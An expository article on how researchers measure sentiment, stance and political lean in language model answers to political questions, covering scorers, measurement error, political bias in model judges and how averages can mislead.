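# Measuring polarization and sentiment variability in language model outputs on political topics

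## What sentiment, stance and political lean mean in a model's answers

People ask large language models about abortion, immigration, taxes and other subjects on which voters disagree, and researchers want to know whether the replies favor one side. A common method is to score how positive or negative each reply is, then report each model's average score and some measure of how far its scores spread out. The measure of spread is often called polarization, though that word has other meanings too.

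The meaning of both numbers depends on what the score of a single answer measures. An answer's tone, the side it takes and its place on a left-right scale are separate properties, and a text can combine them in almost any way.

### From a list of topics to two numbers

A researcher first needs a list of topics, because every later average is over that list. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), a study of which arguments models bring up and how much space they give each one, used 28 debate topics from an existing collection.

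A prompt, the text that the researcher sends to the model, can ask for information ("What would a higher minimum wage do?"), for a verdict, or for an essay on one side. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 11 models and 16 languages, used three matched prompts for each of its 14 topics: one asking for the case in favor, one asking for the case against, and one neutral request. Loaded vocabulary can also shift the stance of an answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared prompts whose terms signal opposite positions on the same issue, and measured how far the stance of the answers moved toward the position that the term signals. Pooled over ten models, the shift was largest on Gaza.

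The third step is to collect the answers, usually several per prompt, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. For each one, it computes a raw score z for every candidate, turns the scores into probabilities and randomly draws one candidate according to those probabilities. The sampling temperature, T, controls how random the draw is, because each candidate's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If two candidates have raw scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the stronger one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5 and about 62% at 2. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks the stronger one.

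*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* set the temperature to 0.7 wherever the provider allowed it. Eight models answered each of the 28 topics five times under each of six instructions about length. This should have produced 6,720 responses, but 75 were missing. Repeating a prompt captures only the variation from random sampling, so it would miss most of the variation found in *Clash of Languages*. In that study, differences among answers from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic made up 88% of the total variance, and they came from the wording of the prompts rather than from random sampling.

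In the fourth step, a scorer gives each answer a number, here from −1 (entirely negative) to +1 (entirely positive). The scorer may be a word list, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. The last step is to summarize the scores. Suppose a model writes about five policies and the scores are +0.5 for a carbon tax, +0.1 for a higher minimum wage, −0.1 for school vouchers, −0.3 for a border wall and −0.7 for the death penalty.

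The mean, or average, is the sum divided by the number of scores, which is here −0.5 / 5 = −0.1. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from that mean. Their distances from −0.1 are 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The squares of these distances are 0.36, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.36, which add up to 0.80. Dividing by five gives 0.16, and the square root of 0.16 is 0.40. Many programs divide by four instead, the usual correction when the five topics are a sample from a larger set, and return 0.45. With so few topics, the choice noticeably changes the result, so a paper should state which divisor it used.

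### Tone, side and target

From here on, sentiment means how positive or negative a text's wording is. Stance means whether the text, whatever its tone, supports or opposes a stated target, which can be a person, a group or a policy. Four short texts about crime and punishment show how sentiment and stance can differ.

| Text | Wording | Stance toward the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "The death penalty is barbaric." | Negative | Against |
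| "Abolition would be a triumph." | Positive | Against |
| "The death penalty is harsh but necessary." | Mostly negative | In favor |
| "Her parents still set a place for her at dinner." | Sad | None |

A scorer that measures only tone puts the "barbaric" and "triumph" sentences at opposite ends of the scale, although both come from opponents of the death penalty. The "harsh but necessary" sentence adapts an example from the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), which notes that such a sentence is negative in tone but supportive in stance. The line about the parents could appear in an argument for execution, an argument against it, or a plain news report.

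Stance is defined only relative to a target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that defends the rights of pregnant women, which is labeled "in favor" if the target is the legalization of abortion and "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. A text can also express a stance toward a target it doesn't mention. For example, if a tweet calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field, a reader can infer that its writer dislikes Donald Trump.

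They also separate neutrality from a lack of evidence about stance. A text is neutral when something in it suggests an even-handed view, as when a tweet grants Hillary Clinton both strengths and weaknesses. If the text offers no clue, the annotator does not know the stance. Annotators found evidence of neutrality in fewer than 1% of the tweets. Model answers probably contain more of it, since chatbots often set out both sides of a dispute. But a balanced essay still differs from a refusal to discuss the topic, even if a scorer gives both a zero.

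Sentiment needs a target as well. Without one, a scorer measures the overall balance of positive and negative wording, including wording about events and bystanders. The sentence "Brave volunteers pulled survivors from the wreckage after the ministry's shameful neglect" is positive about the volunteers and negative about the ministry, and the disaster adds more negative words. A single score blends all of this and could be near zero. *Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013) identified this problem in journalism, where a report of bad news may express no bad opinion of anyone, and treated separating good or bad news from good or bad sentiment toward the target as its own task. A model's answer about immigration that mentions deaths at the border raises the same problem.

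The sign of the score also depends on how the researcher names the target. An answer that praises gun control counts as positive if the target is "gun control" but may count as negative if the target is "gun rights". Two studies of the same answers can therefore report averages of opposite sign if they use different target lists.

A scorer asked for the sentiment toward a target may judge more than the words about it. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and asked seven language models for the sentiment toward the named person. The predictions for the same sentence varied with the name.

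### Why sentiment is a poor stand-in for stance

In some kinds of text, tone is a reliable guide to stance. A film review judges one film, so a reviewer who writes about it in a negative tone nearly always dislikes it. Tone is less reliable in political text, because supporters of a cause spend much of their time attacking what the cause opposes.

Mohammad and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by inferring stance from sentiment. They collected more than 4,000 tweets on five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. To label stance, annotators saw the tweet and its target and judged what they could infer about the tweeter's view of the target. To label sentiment, annotators judged the tweet's language without seeing the target. The researchers then considered a hypothetical sentiment scorer that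 never errs. For each target, they converted its labels to stances using whichever rule worked better, positive means in favor or positive means against, and compared the results with the human stance labels.

This perfect sentiment scorer reached an F-score of 57.2 out of 100. (The F-score combines how often the labels a system assigns are right with how many of the true cases it finds.) Adding whether the tweet's opinion concerned the target raised the score to only 59.6. A rule that ignores the text and always guesses the most common stance toward each target scored 65.2. That comparison slightly understates how well sentiment predicts stance, because opinion on most of the targets was lopsided and the measure pools them. When scores were averaged across targets instead, perfect sentiment scored 53.1 and guessing scored 40.1. But perfect sentiment beat guessing by only one point on abortion,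 and it did worse than guessing on climate change. Sentiment falls short partly because about a quarter of the tweets against a target expressed their opinion about someone or something else.

*Sentiment is Not Stance* (Bestvater and Monroe, 2022) showed that treating sentiment as stance can distort conclusions about public opinion. Bestvater and Monroe hand-labeled a sample of tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a protest against the incoming Trump administration. The correlation between sentiment and stance was 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the 5,876 tweets in negative language, 3,723 approved of the march, because the people who wrote them were angry at the government, not the marchers. Counting positive tweets as support would have given a support rate of 70%, but 87% of the tweets approved of the march.

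Tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court were an even harder case. Supporters were furious about the sexual assault allegations and the delay, opponents were furious about the nominee, and the correlation between tone and stance was 0.03. Bestvater and Monroe trained a classifier on sentiment labels, and it recognized sentiment very well, with an F-score of about 95. But when methods built for sentiment were used to classify stance, their scores fell by more than 30 points on average, and they did little better than chance. When the researchers used the best sentiment classifier to study who supported Kavanaugh, the link between conservative views and support disappeared. It reappeared when they used the same kind of classifier trained on stance labels. A more accurate sentiment classifier would not fix this problem, because it would still measure sentiment rather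 than stance.

Researchers now often ask a language model to score the "sentiment" of a text. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) tested what three models of that year measure when given this request. Each model labeled documents three times, once each for sentiment, emotional tone and stance. The sentiment labels mostly matched the labels for emotional tone. On 2,390 tweets about politicians, the stance prompt came closest to the human stance labels with every model, and by a large margin with the two larger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Burnham recommends naming the desired property in the prompt.

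All three papers tested short texts written by people. A chatbot's answer is usually longer and often presents arguments it does not endorse, so its tone can differ from its stance in more ways. There is little reason to expect tone to be a better guide to stance in these answers. Scoring stance directly can also give inconsistent results. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) assessed models' stances using posts by politicians from ruling and opposition parties in several countries, and the results had limited consistency across prompting methods.

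### Why tone can still matter

One can still defend sentiment scores by arguing that tone affects readers even when the stance is balanced. An answer may be unfair in practice if it gives three arguments for each side but describes one side's in grim language and the other's in cheerful language.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than this reply makes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages on four debated topics. Those who read an AI summary framed around either benefits or harms reported attitudes and policy support closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary. But the two kinds of summary differed in substance as well as tone, so the experiment does not show that wording alone caused the difference.

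*Lost Before Translation* (2026) had participants read a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, either in the original or after a long chain of AI retellings that kept the same lines of argument. Readers rated the original 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly and the retold version 4.46. Their support for hosting the speaker hardly differed (4.84 against 4.71), but readers of the retold version were less confident in their position. Retelling changes structure and emphasis as well as tone, but the result still suggests that wording can change whether people consider an answer fair without changing which side they take. That is reason enough to measure tone, as long as nobody reports tone as stance.

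A positive-to-negative scale leaves out much of tone. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* that two news articles can be equally negative while one evokes anger and the other sadness. They therefore scored partisan news on three scales: valence (how pleasant the language is), arousal (how agitated it is) and dominance (how much control or authority it conveys). Anger and sadness are both low in valence, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. In their sample, mean arousal was 7.52 for left-leaning articles, 7.42 for right-leaning articles and 7.29 for centrist articles, and only the gap between left and center was statistically significant. These differences are small and concern news articles rather than chatbot answers. The same limitation applies to chatbots, though, because a furious answer about police shootings and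 a mournful one can both score −0.6, and the difference between them won't show up in the average or the standard deviation.

### From stance to political lean

Political lean is where a text or a model falls on a scale such as left to right. To work it out from stance, a researcher has to decide which side of each issue belongs to which end of the scale. If we assume, generously, that tone matched stance in the earlier example, we can use its five invented sentiment scores as stance scores. In American politics, a carbon tax and a higher minimum wage are causes of the left, while school vouchers, a border wall and the death penalty are causes of the right. Flipping the sign of the scores for the right's causes, so that plus always means left, gives +0.5, +0.1, +0.1, +0.3 and +0.7, with a mean of +0.34. The answers lean left on every topic, even though their average sentiment is close to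 zero.

Some topics are hard to sort this way. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* had two language models independently assign its 28 topics to an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), and kept only the labels on which both agreed. Two topics ended up on neither axis.

Lean scores have a mean and a spread, as sentiment scores do. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on 20 role-play scenarios, from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Claude had a mean of 24.79 and a standard deviation of 12.98. Grok had a mean of −7.81 and a standard deviation of 30.83, a spread so wide that its slight conservative lean was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

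The measured lean also depends on what the researcher asks. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss political questionnaire, and their answers agreed most with left-wing parties, as earlier research had found. When asked to vote on Swiss referendums, the models agreed most with centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which Barmettler interprets as aversion to change. A scorer that looked only for opposition would find a lot of it in those two models' votes but no political lean.

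Sentiment and lean have some connection. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, June 2026) tried to measure it using 9,830 news articles from AllSides, a US service whose in-house experts rate articles as left, center or right. The study used those ratings as one set of ideology labels and took three more sets from language models: standard GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini after extra training on the experts' labels, and Llama-3.3-70B. Llama also identified the people and concepts in each article and scored the tone toward each from −1 to +1, and a second step combined these sentiment scores by topic. The study used the same sentiment scores with all four sets of labels, so any difference between the four sets of results had to come from the labels.

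Chatterjee used double machine learning to isolate the effect of sentiment. One model predicts an article's ideology label from the topics it covers, and another predicts its sentiment scores from the same information. The method then estimates the effect from how the two models' errors vary together. Labels are coded as 0 for left, 1 for center and 2 for right, so each estimate is the expected change in the label when sentiment toward one topic rises by one standard deviation.

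Of the 20 most frequent topics, nine had a statistically significant effect under at least one set of labels, and six under all four. Warmer language about Donald Trump or the Republican Party moved the label to the right, while warmer language about Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or healthcare moved it to the left. The number of articles on a topic did not explain whether it had an effect. "Elections", the largest topic with 1,709 articles, had no significant effect under any set of labels, while "Democratic Party", with 261, had one under all four. Five of the six consistent topics are names of politicians or parties. Immigration and the economy, both widely contested issues, had no significant effect under any set of labels. These results give little support for inferring political lean from average sentiment across a list of policy issues.

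The effects were also small. One standard deviation of extra warmth toward Trump moved an article 0.043 of a category to the right by the human labels and 0.106 by Llama's, about two and a half times as much. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 0.086 before extra training on human labels and 0.045 after it. Llama's figure might be high partly because the same model judged both tone and ideology, but that cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's high figure before the extra training.

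The word "cause" in the title is hard to justify with these data, because nobody rewrote an article to make it warmer and then had it rated again. Chatterjee also did not control for the outlet, and an outlet that praises Trump probably gives readers other signs of its politics. No human checked the sentiment scores, so the estimates strictly concern tone as Llama scored it.

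## How texts are scored and what errors the scoring adds

Word lists, trained classifiers and language models that follow written instructions use different information from a text, so they can score even a short sentence differently. One example is "The carbon tax is not a fair or effective policy," which most readers would call negative. Its scores below are invented for illustration.

### One sentence scored three ways

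A word list assigns a fixed value to each word it contains. Suppose a program scores the sentence "The law is not fair or effective" using a list that gives "fair" +0.5 and "effective" +0.7 and has no entry for the other words. The program averages the two values rather than adding them, so that long texts don't get larger scores just for having more words. The sentence scores +0.6, even though it criticizes the law, because a plain list doesn't account for "not".

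Some programs add grammar rules. VADER, for example, reverses the value of an emotional word when a negation is nearby. If the rule covers the three words after "not", it reverses "fair" but misses "effective", the fourth word. The values become −0.5 and +0.7, so the sentence still has a positive score, +0.1.

In tests reported in *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* (Plisiecki, 2026), such rules added almost no accuracy. On a set of English sentences, scores from a plain word list had a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings of how positive the sentences were, compared with 0.46 for VADER and 0.75 for a trained model. On Polish political texts, the correlation was 0.57 for the word list and 0.88 for the trained model.

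A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labeled. It can pick up patterns that span several words, including many uses of "not", and it usually returns a probability for each class. For the carbon tax sentence, these might be 5% positive, 15% neutral and 80% negative. But learned rules about negation can be crude. Plisiecki also built a network that works from sentence structure and word values without access to the words. It correctly scored "I am not happy" (0.43) lower than "I am happy" (0.68), but it also gave 0.43 to "I am happy, and not tall", where "not" doesn't apply to "happy".

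A language model can score texts without labeled examples. The researcher might write: "Rate the sentiment toward the carbon tax from −1 (entirely negative) to +1 (entirely positive). Reply with a number only." The model might return −0.6. A model used this way is often called a judge. Its main advantage is that the researcher can name a target in the instruction. In *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), the model first listed the politicians and parties mentioned in a speech, then rated the speaker's attitude toward each one. It was told to ignore the circumstances of those politicians and parties, so that bad news about them would not count as criticism.

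The list of permitted answers can also hide differences between texts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) had judges read a narrative and reply 0 if it favored one option, 1 if it favored the other, and 2 if it was neutral, applied equally to both, or said there was too little information to choose. A balanced narrative and one that declines to choose both score 2, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart.

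### From class probabilities to a number

The usual way to turn a classifier's probabilities into a score between −1 and +1 is to subtract the probability of negative from the probability of positive. This equals the probability-weighted average when positive counts as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1. The carbon tax sentence scores 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75.

Many studies instead keep only the most likely label, which discards much of the information in the probabilities. Suppose one answer is scored 34% positive, 33% neutral and 33% negative, and another 90%, 5% and 5%. Both get the label "positive" and count as +1. Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one gives 0.01 for the first and 0.85 for the second.

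The effect on the spread can be even larger. If half of a model's answers get 34/33/33 and the other half get 33/33/34, the probabilities are almost identical, and scores based on them have a standard deviation of 0.01. With labels, half the answers become +1 and half become −1, so the standard deviation is 1, the highest possible on this scale. The model then looks sharply divided, even though the classifier's probabilities were nearly even for every answer.

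Probabilities express the classifier's confidence rather than the strength of the language. A classifier can therefore give "The plan has some merit" nearly the same probability of being positive as a passage of ecstatic praise.

Model judges lose information in a similar way when the scale is coarse. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) reviews research showing that language models are more reliable when they compare two texts than when they rate each one alone. Much of that difference disappears if the rating scale is fine enough, or if the researcher uses the model's probabilities for all permitted ratings instead of only the rating it prints.

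### What scoring errors do to the average and the spread

A simple model of measurement error separates the ways in which a scorer can go wrong:

observed score = a + b × true score + noise

Here the true score is what a large group of careful readers would give the text on average. The offset, a, is an amount added to every score. The scale factor, b, stretches the scores if it is above 1 and compresses them if it is below 1. Noise is error that varies from text to text, averages zero and has no connection with the true score. It follows that:

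observed mean = a + b × true mean

observed variance = b² × true variance + noise variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The offset changes only the average, while the scale factor changes both the average and the spread. Noise raises the spread and adds chance error to the average, but that error shrinks as the number of answers grows.

Suppose a model's answers have a true mean of 0 and a true standard deviation of 0.5. The scorer multiplies each true score by b = 0.6, adds a = 0.15, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The observed mean is 0.15, so a balanced model looks mildly positive. Compression alone would reduce the standard deviation to 0.30, but noise raises it to about 0.36, because the observed variance is 0.6² × 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.13.

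Because these two errors work in opposite directions, the observed spread can be right by accident. With the same scorer, a second model with a true standard deviation of 0.25 would also have an observed standard deviation of 0.25. A third model whose answers were all equally positive would have an observed standard deviation of 0.20. The first model's true spread is twice the second's, but its observed spread is only 1.4 times as large. Scoring more answers won't help, because the scorer adds noise to each new answer too.

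Researchers often validate a scorer by reporting its correlation with human ratings. The offset and any positive scale factor leave the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't rule out either problem. In the first example, the observed scores would correlate at 0.83 with the true ones. That would pass as good validation in many papers, although the average is off by 0.15 and the standard deviation is 28% too low.

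Correlations for chatbot answers about politics can be much lower than that. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the mean score of three model judges with the mean rating of three people on 100 answers, using a scale from extreme left to extreme right. The correlation was 0.626, so the human ratings account for only about 39% of the variance in the judges' scores. The test was meant to be hard, using answers from the condition in which the judges agreed with each other least. Some of the disagreement between the judges and the people also comes from the human raters. Even so, a standard deviation computed from scores like these would contain a lot of noise.

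There is also some evidence of compression. Attia and Chudziak cite a 2025 study in which models' estimates of party positions were less extreme than those of human coders. In their own experiment, seven models answered questions about how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasized various issues. The models correctly identified which of four parties emphasized an issue most 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When they had to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, less than the 37.9% they would have scored by always giving the same level. The models were answering from memory, and placement accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt contained the correct levels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that judges misplace a text they are given, but it is a good reason to check a scorer's levels separately from its rankings.

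### Political bias in scorers

A constant offset is fairly harmless in comparisons. If the same scorer rates two models' answers, it adds 0.15 to both averages, and the difference between them stays the same. The offset is a bigger problem when it varies with the person or subject the text is about.

Suppose a scorer adds 0.1 to texts about the left's causes and subtracts 0.1 from texts about the right's causes. A model gives perfectly neutral answers about an equal number of causes from each side. Its average sentiment is correctly 0, but its standard deviation is 0.1, entirely because of the scorer. If the researcher then flips the sign for the right's causes to calculate political lean, the error becomes +0.1 on every topic, and the neutral model appears to lean left.

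Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025), in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, found an offset of this kind in a Polish sentiment model that their own laboratory had built. The model scored the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then inside neutral and political sentences. The names alone scored between 42.3 and 56.6 on a 0–100 scale. A politician's party and gender together explained 52–67% of the variance, depending on the type of text. Those figures are probably too high because the regressions included only 22 politicians, and the usual correction for the number of predictors lowers them to 37–56%. Adding a politician's name could move a text's score by up to 6 points, equivalent to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1.

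The governing right-wing coalition scored lowest, and the opposition parties scored higher, including one further to the right, so the bias did not follow a left-right pattern. It also did not match public trust in the politicians or the average tone of the training texts that mentioned them. Plisiecki and colleagues think the most likely source is the 20 people who labeled the training data, even though they were instructed to rate the emotion in the text and not their own reaction. The texts that mentioned the politicians made up less than 6% of the training data (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024, preprint of the study). When the researchers removed those texts and retrained the model, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

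The preprint recommends word lists as a politically neutral alternative, because people rate each word separately and anyone can inspect the values. But word lists can also shift scores by topic. If "death" has a negative value, every answer about the death penalty gets a lower score, whichever side it takes. Plisiecki's later network, which has no access to the words, is meant as a compromise. Its correlation with human ratings of Polish political texts was 0.72, between the word list and the fully trained model. Party and gender explained only 8–14% of the variance in its scores for the same politicians. No party effect was statistically significant, but 22 politicians are too few to rule out a smaller bias.

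Early tests of language models as judges found larger effects. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) asked four models whether each of 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos was positive, neutral or negative. Every statement appeared once without a party name and once with each of four party names. Attributing a statement to the Greens made a "positive" rating 13.9 percentage points more likely, and attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" rating 17.2 points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, human coders had reacted only to the names of these two parties, but the models also reacted to those of the two center parties. When both groups were analyzed in the same way, the Greens' name raised positive ratings by 22 points among people and by about 46 among models.

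Using the party name is reasonable if the goal is to infer a party's policy. A promise of "a modern and objective immigration policy" probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party, so the name helps a reader guess what the speaker intends. But the name should not affect a score that is supposed to describe the wording, which was identical.

*Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's judgments of news articles with human labels of left, center and right. The model called left-leaning articles "center" more often than right-leaning ones. In one of the two article collections, the gap was 6 percentage points overall, but it varied widely by topic and reversed on some, including coverage of the Trump administration. A scoring error that varies by topic increases the measured spread across topics, even if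 it nearly cancels out in the average.

They also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be unbiased. The gap fell from 6 points to 1, but the share of slanted articles that the model correctly labeled as slanted fell from 15.4% to 6.7%. The instruction mostly made the model less likely to call anything slanted. In the error model's terms, it reduced the offset by compressing the scale.

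GPT-3.5 and the other models in these two studies are now several generations old. More recent studies have found similar problems, but the models they tested have also since been replaced. Elbouanani and colleagues put different politicians' names into the same sentences and found that the models scored left and centrist politicians higher than right and far-right ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. It was also stronger in the larger Qwen and Llama models than in the smaller ones, so scoring texts with a more capable model does not necessarily make the scores more neutral.

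A judge can also infer political lean from the topic alone. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Media Bias Detector*, used GPT-4o to label the tone and lean of articles from ten prominent online news publishers. They asked for explanations of the lean labels and found that the model linked climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. If a judge like this rates a chatbot's answers, the lean score depends partly on which topics the researcher chose. Wang and colleagues argue that differences between articles on the same event remain informative, and that tone is less vulnerable than lean. The first point holds as long as the judge makes the same error on both articles, but the name-swapping results give reason to doubt how much less vulnerable tone is.

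Model judges' explanations do not reliably reveal such errors. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), model judges favored responses labeled as written in 2025 over those labeled as written in 1950, and responses labeled as human-written over those labeled as machine-written. Their explanations never mentioned the labels.

Not all the evidence points toward political bias. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested three models on four labeling tasks and found that they did not mainly side with particular demographic groups of annotators. Disagreement among the human annotators was the best predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them. This is reassuring about whose views the labels reflect, but the study did not test whether scores change with the politician or party in the text. The result also suggests that noise is greatest on contentious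 texts, which would inflate the measured spread on the topics these studies examine.

### How to check a scorer

The basic check is to have people score a sample of the same answers. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers independently labeled bias in news texts using written guidelines, then settled their disagreements in discussion. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.65–0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The guidelines had separate categories for "unbiased" and "unclear", so that balanced texts were not grouped with texts that gave too little evidence to judge.

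A researcher who has human scores can fit a line that predicts the scorer's output from the average human score. The intercept estimates a, the slope estimates b, and the scatter around the line estimates the noise. The researcher can then use these estimates to correct the measured spread. In the earlier example, subtracting the noise variance from the measured variance of 0.13 leaves 0.09, whose square root is 0.3, and dividing by the slope of 0.6 recovers the true standard deviation of 0.5. Errors in the human ratings make the slope look flatter than it is, so each text needs several raters.

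The raters should work without seeing the scorer's output. Wang and colleagues instead had people read the model's labels and judge whether they were reasonable, on the grounds that people often disagree about long articles anyway. This can catch absurd labels, but a person who sees "leans Democratic" first may accept it where they would have chosen "neutral" themselves, so the check could easily miss a modest, consistent offset in the labels.

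A scorer can give the same labels on every run and still disagree with human coders, so its labels need to be compared with human ones. The Llama models tested by Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave almost identical labels in ten repeated runs, but the better of them reached only 0.56 agreement with human coders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement can also depend on which party a statement is attributed to. GPT-4o's agreement with the coders was 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for the same statements attributed to the Freedom Party, so testing it on only one party's texts would have given a misleading estimate of its agreement with the coders.

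Each language needs its own sample. An English classifier and an Urdu one have separate offsets and scale factors, so a gap between a model's English and Urdu averages may come entirely from the scorers. Translating everything into English first can make the scores less accurate. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* found that its model judge did significantly better on the original text than on a machine translation, even in Hungarian.

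Researchers can test for political offsets without human labels by changing only the politician's name in a sentence. If the score changes, the name caused the change. Elbouanani and colleagues found that replacing real politicians with invented names of the same gender, age and nationality removed most of the political pattern and slightly improved accuracy, so researchers can also replace names in answers before scoring them. Women's names still scored slightly higher than men's. Policies are harder to swap because replacing "gun control" with "gun rights" changes what the sentence means. Researchers can instead write two paragraphs that praise the two policies in matching terms and check that they get the same score.

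Balanced control texts, such as the one in *PoliticsBench*, show what score a scorer gives to text that favors neither side. One control text per topic can reveal offsets that differ between topics, but detecting compression requires texts of known and varying strength.

Researchers can also use several judges, preferably none of them the model being tested. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 labeled about 70% of its own generated articles centrist, while two other methods, based on word choice and on similarity to labeled articles, classified about 15% as centrist. The judges also should not be given a political persona. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a strong political persona could move a model's sentiment labels away from the human ones.

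Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors that differ between them, but it leaves any error they share. Suppose three judges score every text too high, by 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16. They will agree almost perfectly about a balanced text, but all of them will score it as positive. Judges that learned from similar text can easily associate the same parties with praise or blame, and human annotators with similar politics can also share a bias.

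Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much error judges share. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of effectively independent judges:

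effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

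Judging sentiment is a different task, so the correlation could be higher or lower. If it were the same, averaging nine judges would cut the noise in the earlier example from 0.2 to about 0.14, compared with 0.07 for independent judges. Averaging would not reduce a shared offset of 0.15. Agreement is more informative when the scorers work in different ways. A word list fails on negation and a model judge may react to party names, so a result that appears with both is less likely to come from either error.

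## The average and the meaning of a score of zero

Average sentiment is the sum of the scores divided by the number of answers. If the scorer uses only three labels, positive (+1), neutral (0) and negative (−1), this formula reduces to:

average = share positive − share negative

A model whose answers are 45% positive, 35% neutral and 20% negative has an average of +0.25, and so does a model whose answers are 25% positive and 75% neutral. The average doesn't show this difference, so a paper should also report the three shares.

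### Weights and directions

The formula gives every answer the same weight, so topics with more answers count for more. Suppose a researcher collects 80 answers about immigration with an average of +0.5 and 20 about taxation with an average of −0.5. Averaging all 100 answers gives +0.3, while averaging the two topic averages gives 0. Giving each topic equal weight is usually safer for comparing models, because different models fail to return usable answers on different prompts. If one model returned few usable answers about taxation, the average of all its answers would mostly describe immigration.

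Even then, the result depends on the topic list. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 issues before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. Of the issues, 97 came from voting guides, which are websites that match users with parties. Sixteen of those 97 concern the economy and eight education and childcare, so an average that weights every issue equally would give the economy twice the weight of education and childcare.

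As with political lean, a researcher must choose which side of each topic counts as positive before averaging. Support for a law and support for reforming it have opposite signs, and mixing them can hide a large difference between models. For example, one of the Swedish proposals would introduce a third legal gender, and another would repeal the Gender Recognition Act, the law on changing one's legal gender. Bruinsma and colleagues scored the texts from −2 (entirely against the proposal as worded) to +2 (entirely in favor). The last two columns below are calculated from their scores.

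| | Third legal gender | Repeal of the Act | Average as worded | Average with repeal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −0.46 | +1.92 | +0.73 | −1.19 |
| Mean of the other five models | +0.83 | +0.79 | +0.81 | +0.02 |

When the items are scored as worded, Grok looks almost the same as the other models. Reversing the sign of the repeal item, so that a positive score always means the more liberal position on legal gender, separates them by 1.2 points. Bruinsma and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by measuring how far apart two models are on each issue and averaging those distances, which doesn't require a common direction. But some topics, such as "How does AI affect society?" (one of the 107 items), have no direction at all, because nobody can be for or against them.

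The other five models' average of +0.02 is also misleading. These models tended to write in favor of both gender proposals, and the two positive scores canceled out once one of them changed sign, so the near-zero average doesn't mean the texts were balanced.

### What an average of zero can mean

Agreeing with opposite proposals is one of several ways to reach zero. The table shows idealized cases with 100 answers each.

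| What the model does | Positive / neutral / negative | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Describes issues in neutral language | 0 / 100 / 0 | Read the texts |
| Gives balanced arguments for both sides | 0 / 100 / 0 | Read the texts, or label balance separately |
| Refuses, with refusals counted as zero | 0 / 100 / 0 | Report the refusal rate |
| Answers at random | 33 / 34 / 33 | Repeat the same prompts |
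| Strongly favors some topics and opposes others | 50 / 0 / 50 | Average each topic separately |
| Agrees with whatever the prompt proposes | 50 / 0 / 50 | Ask about opposite proposals |

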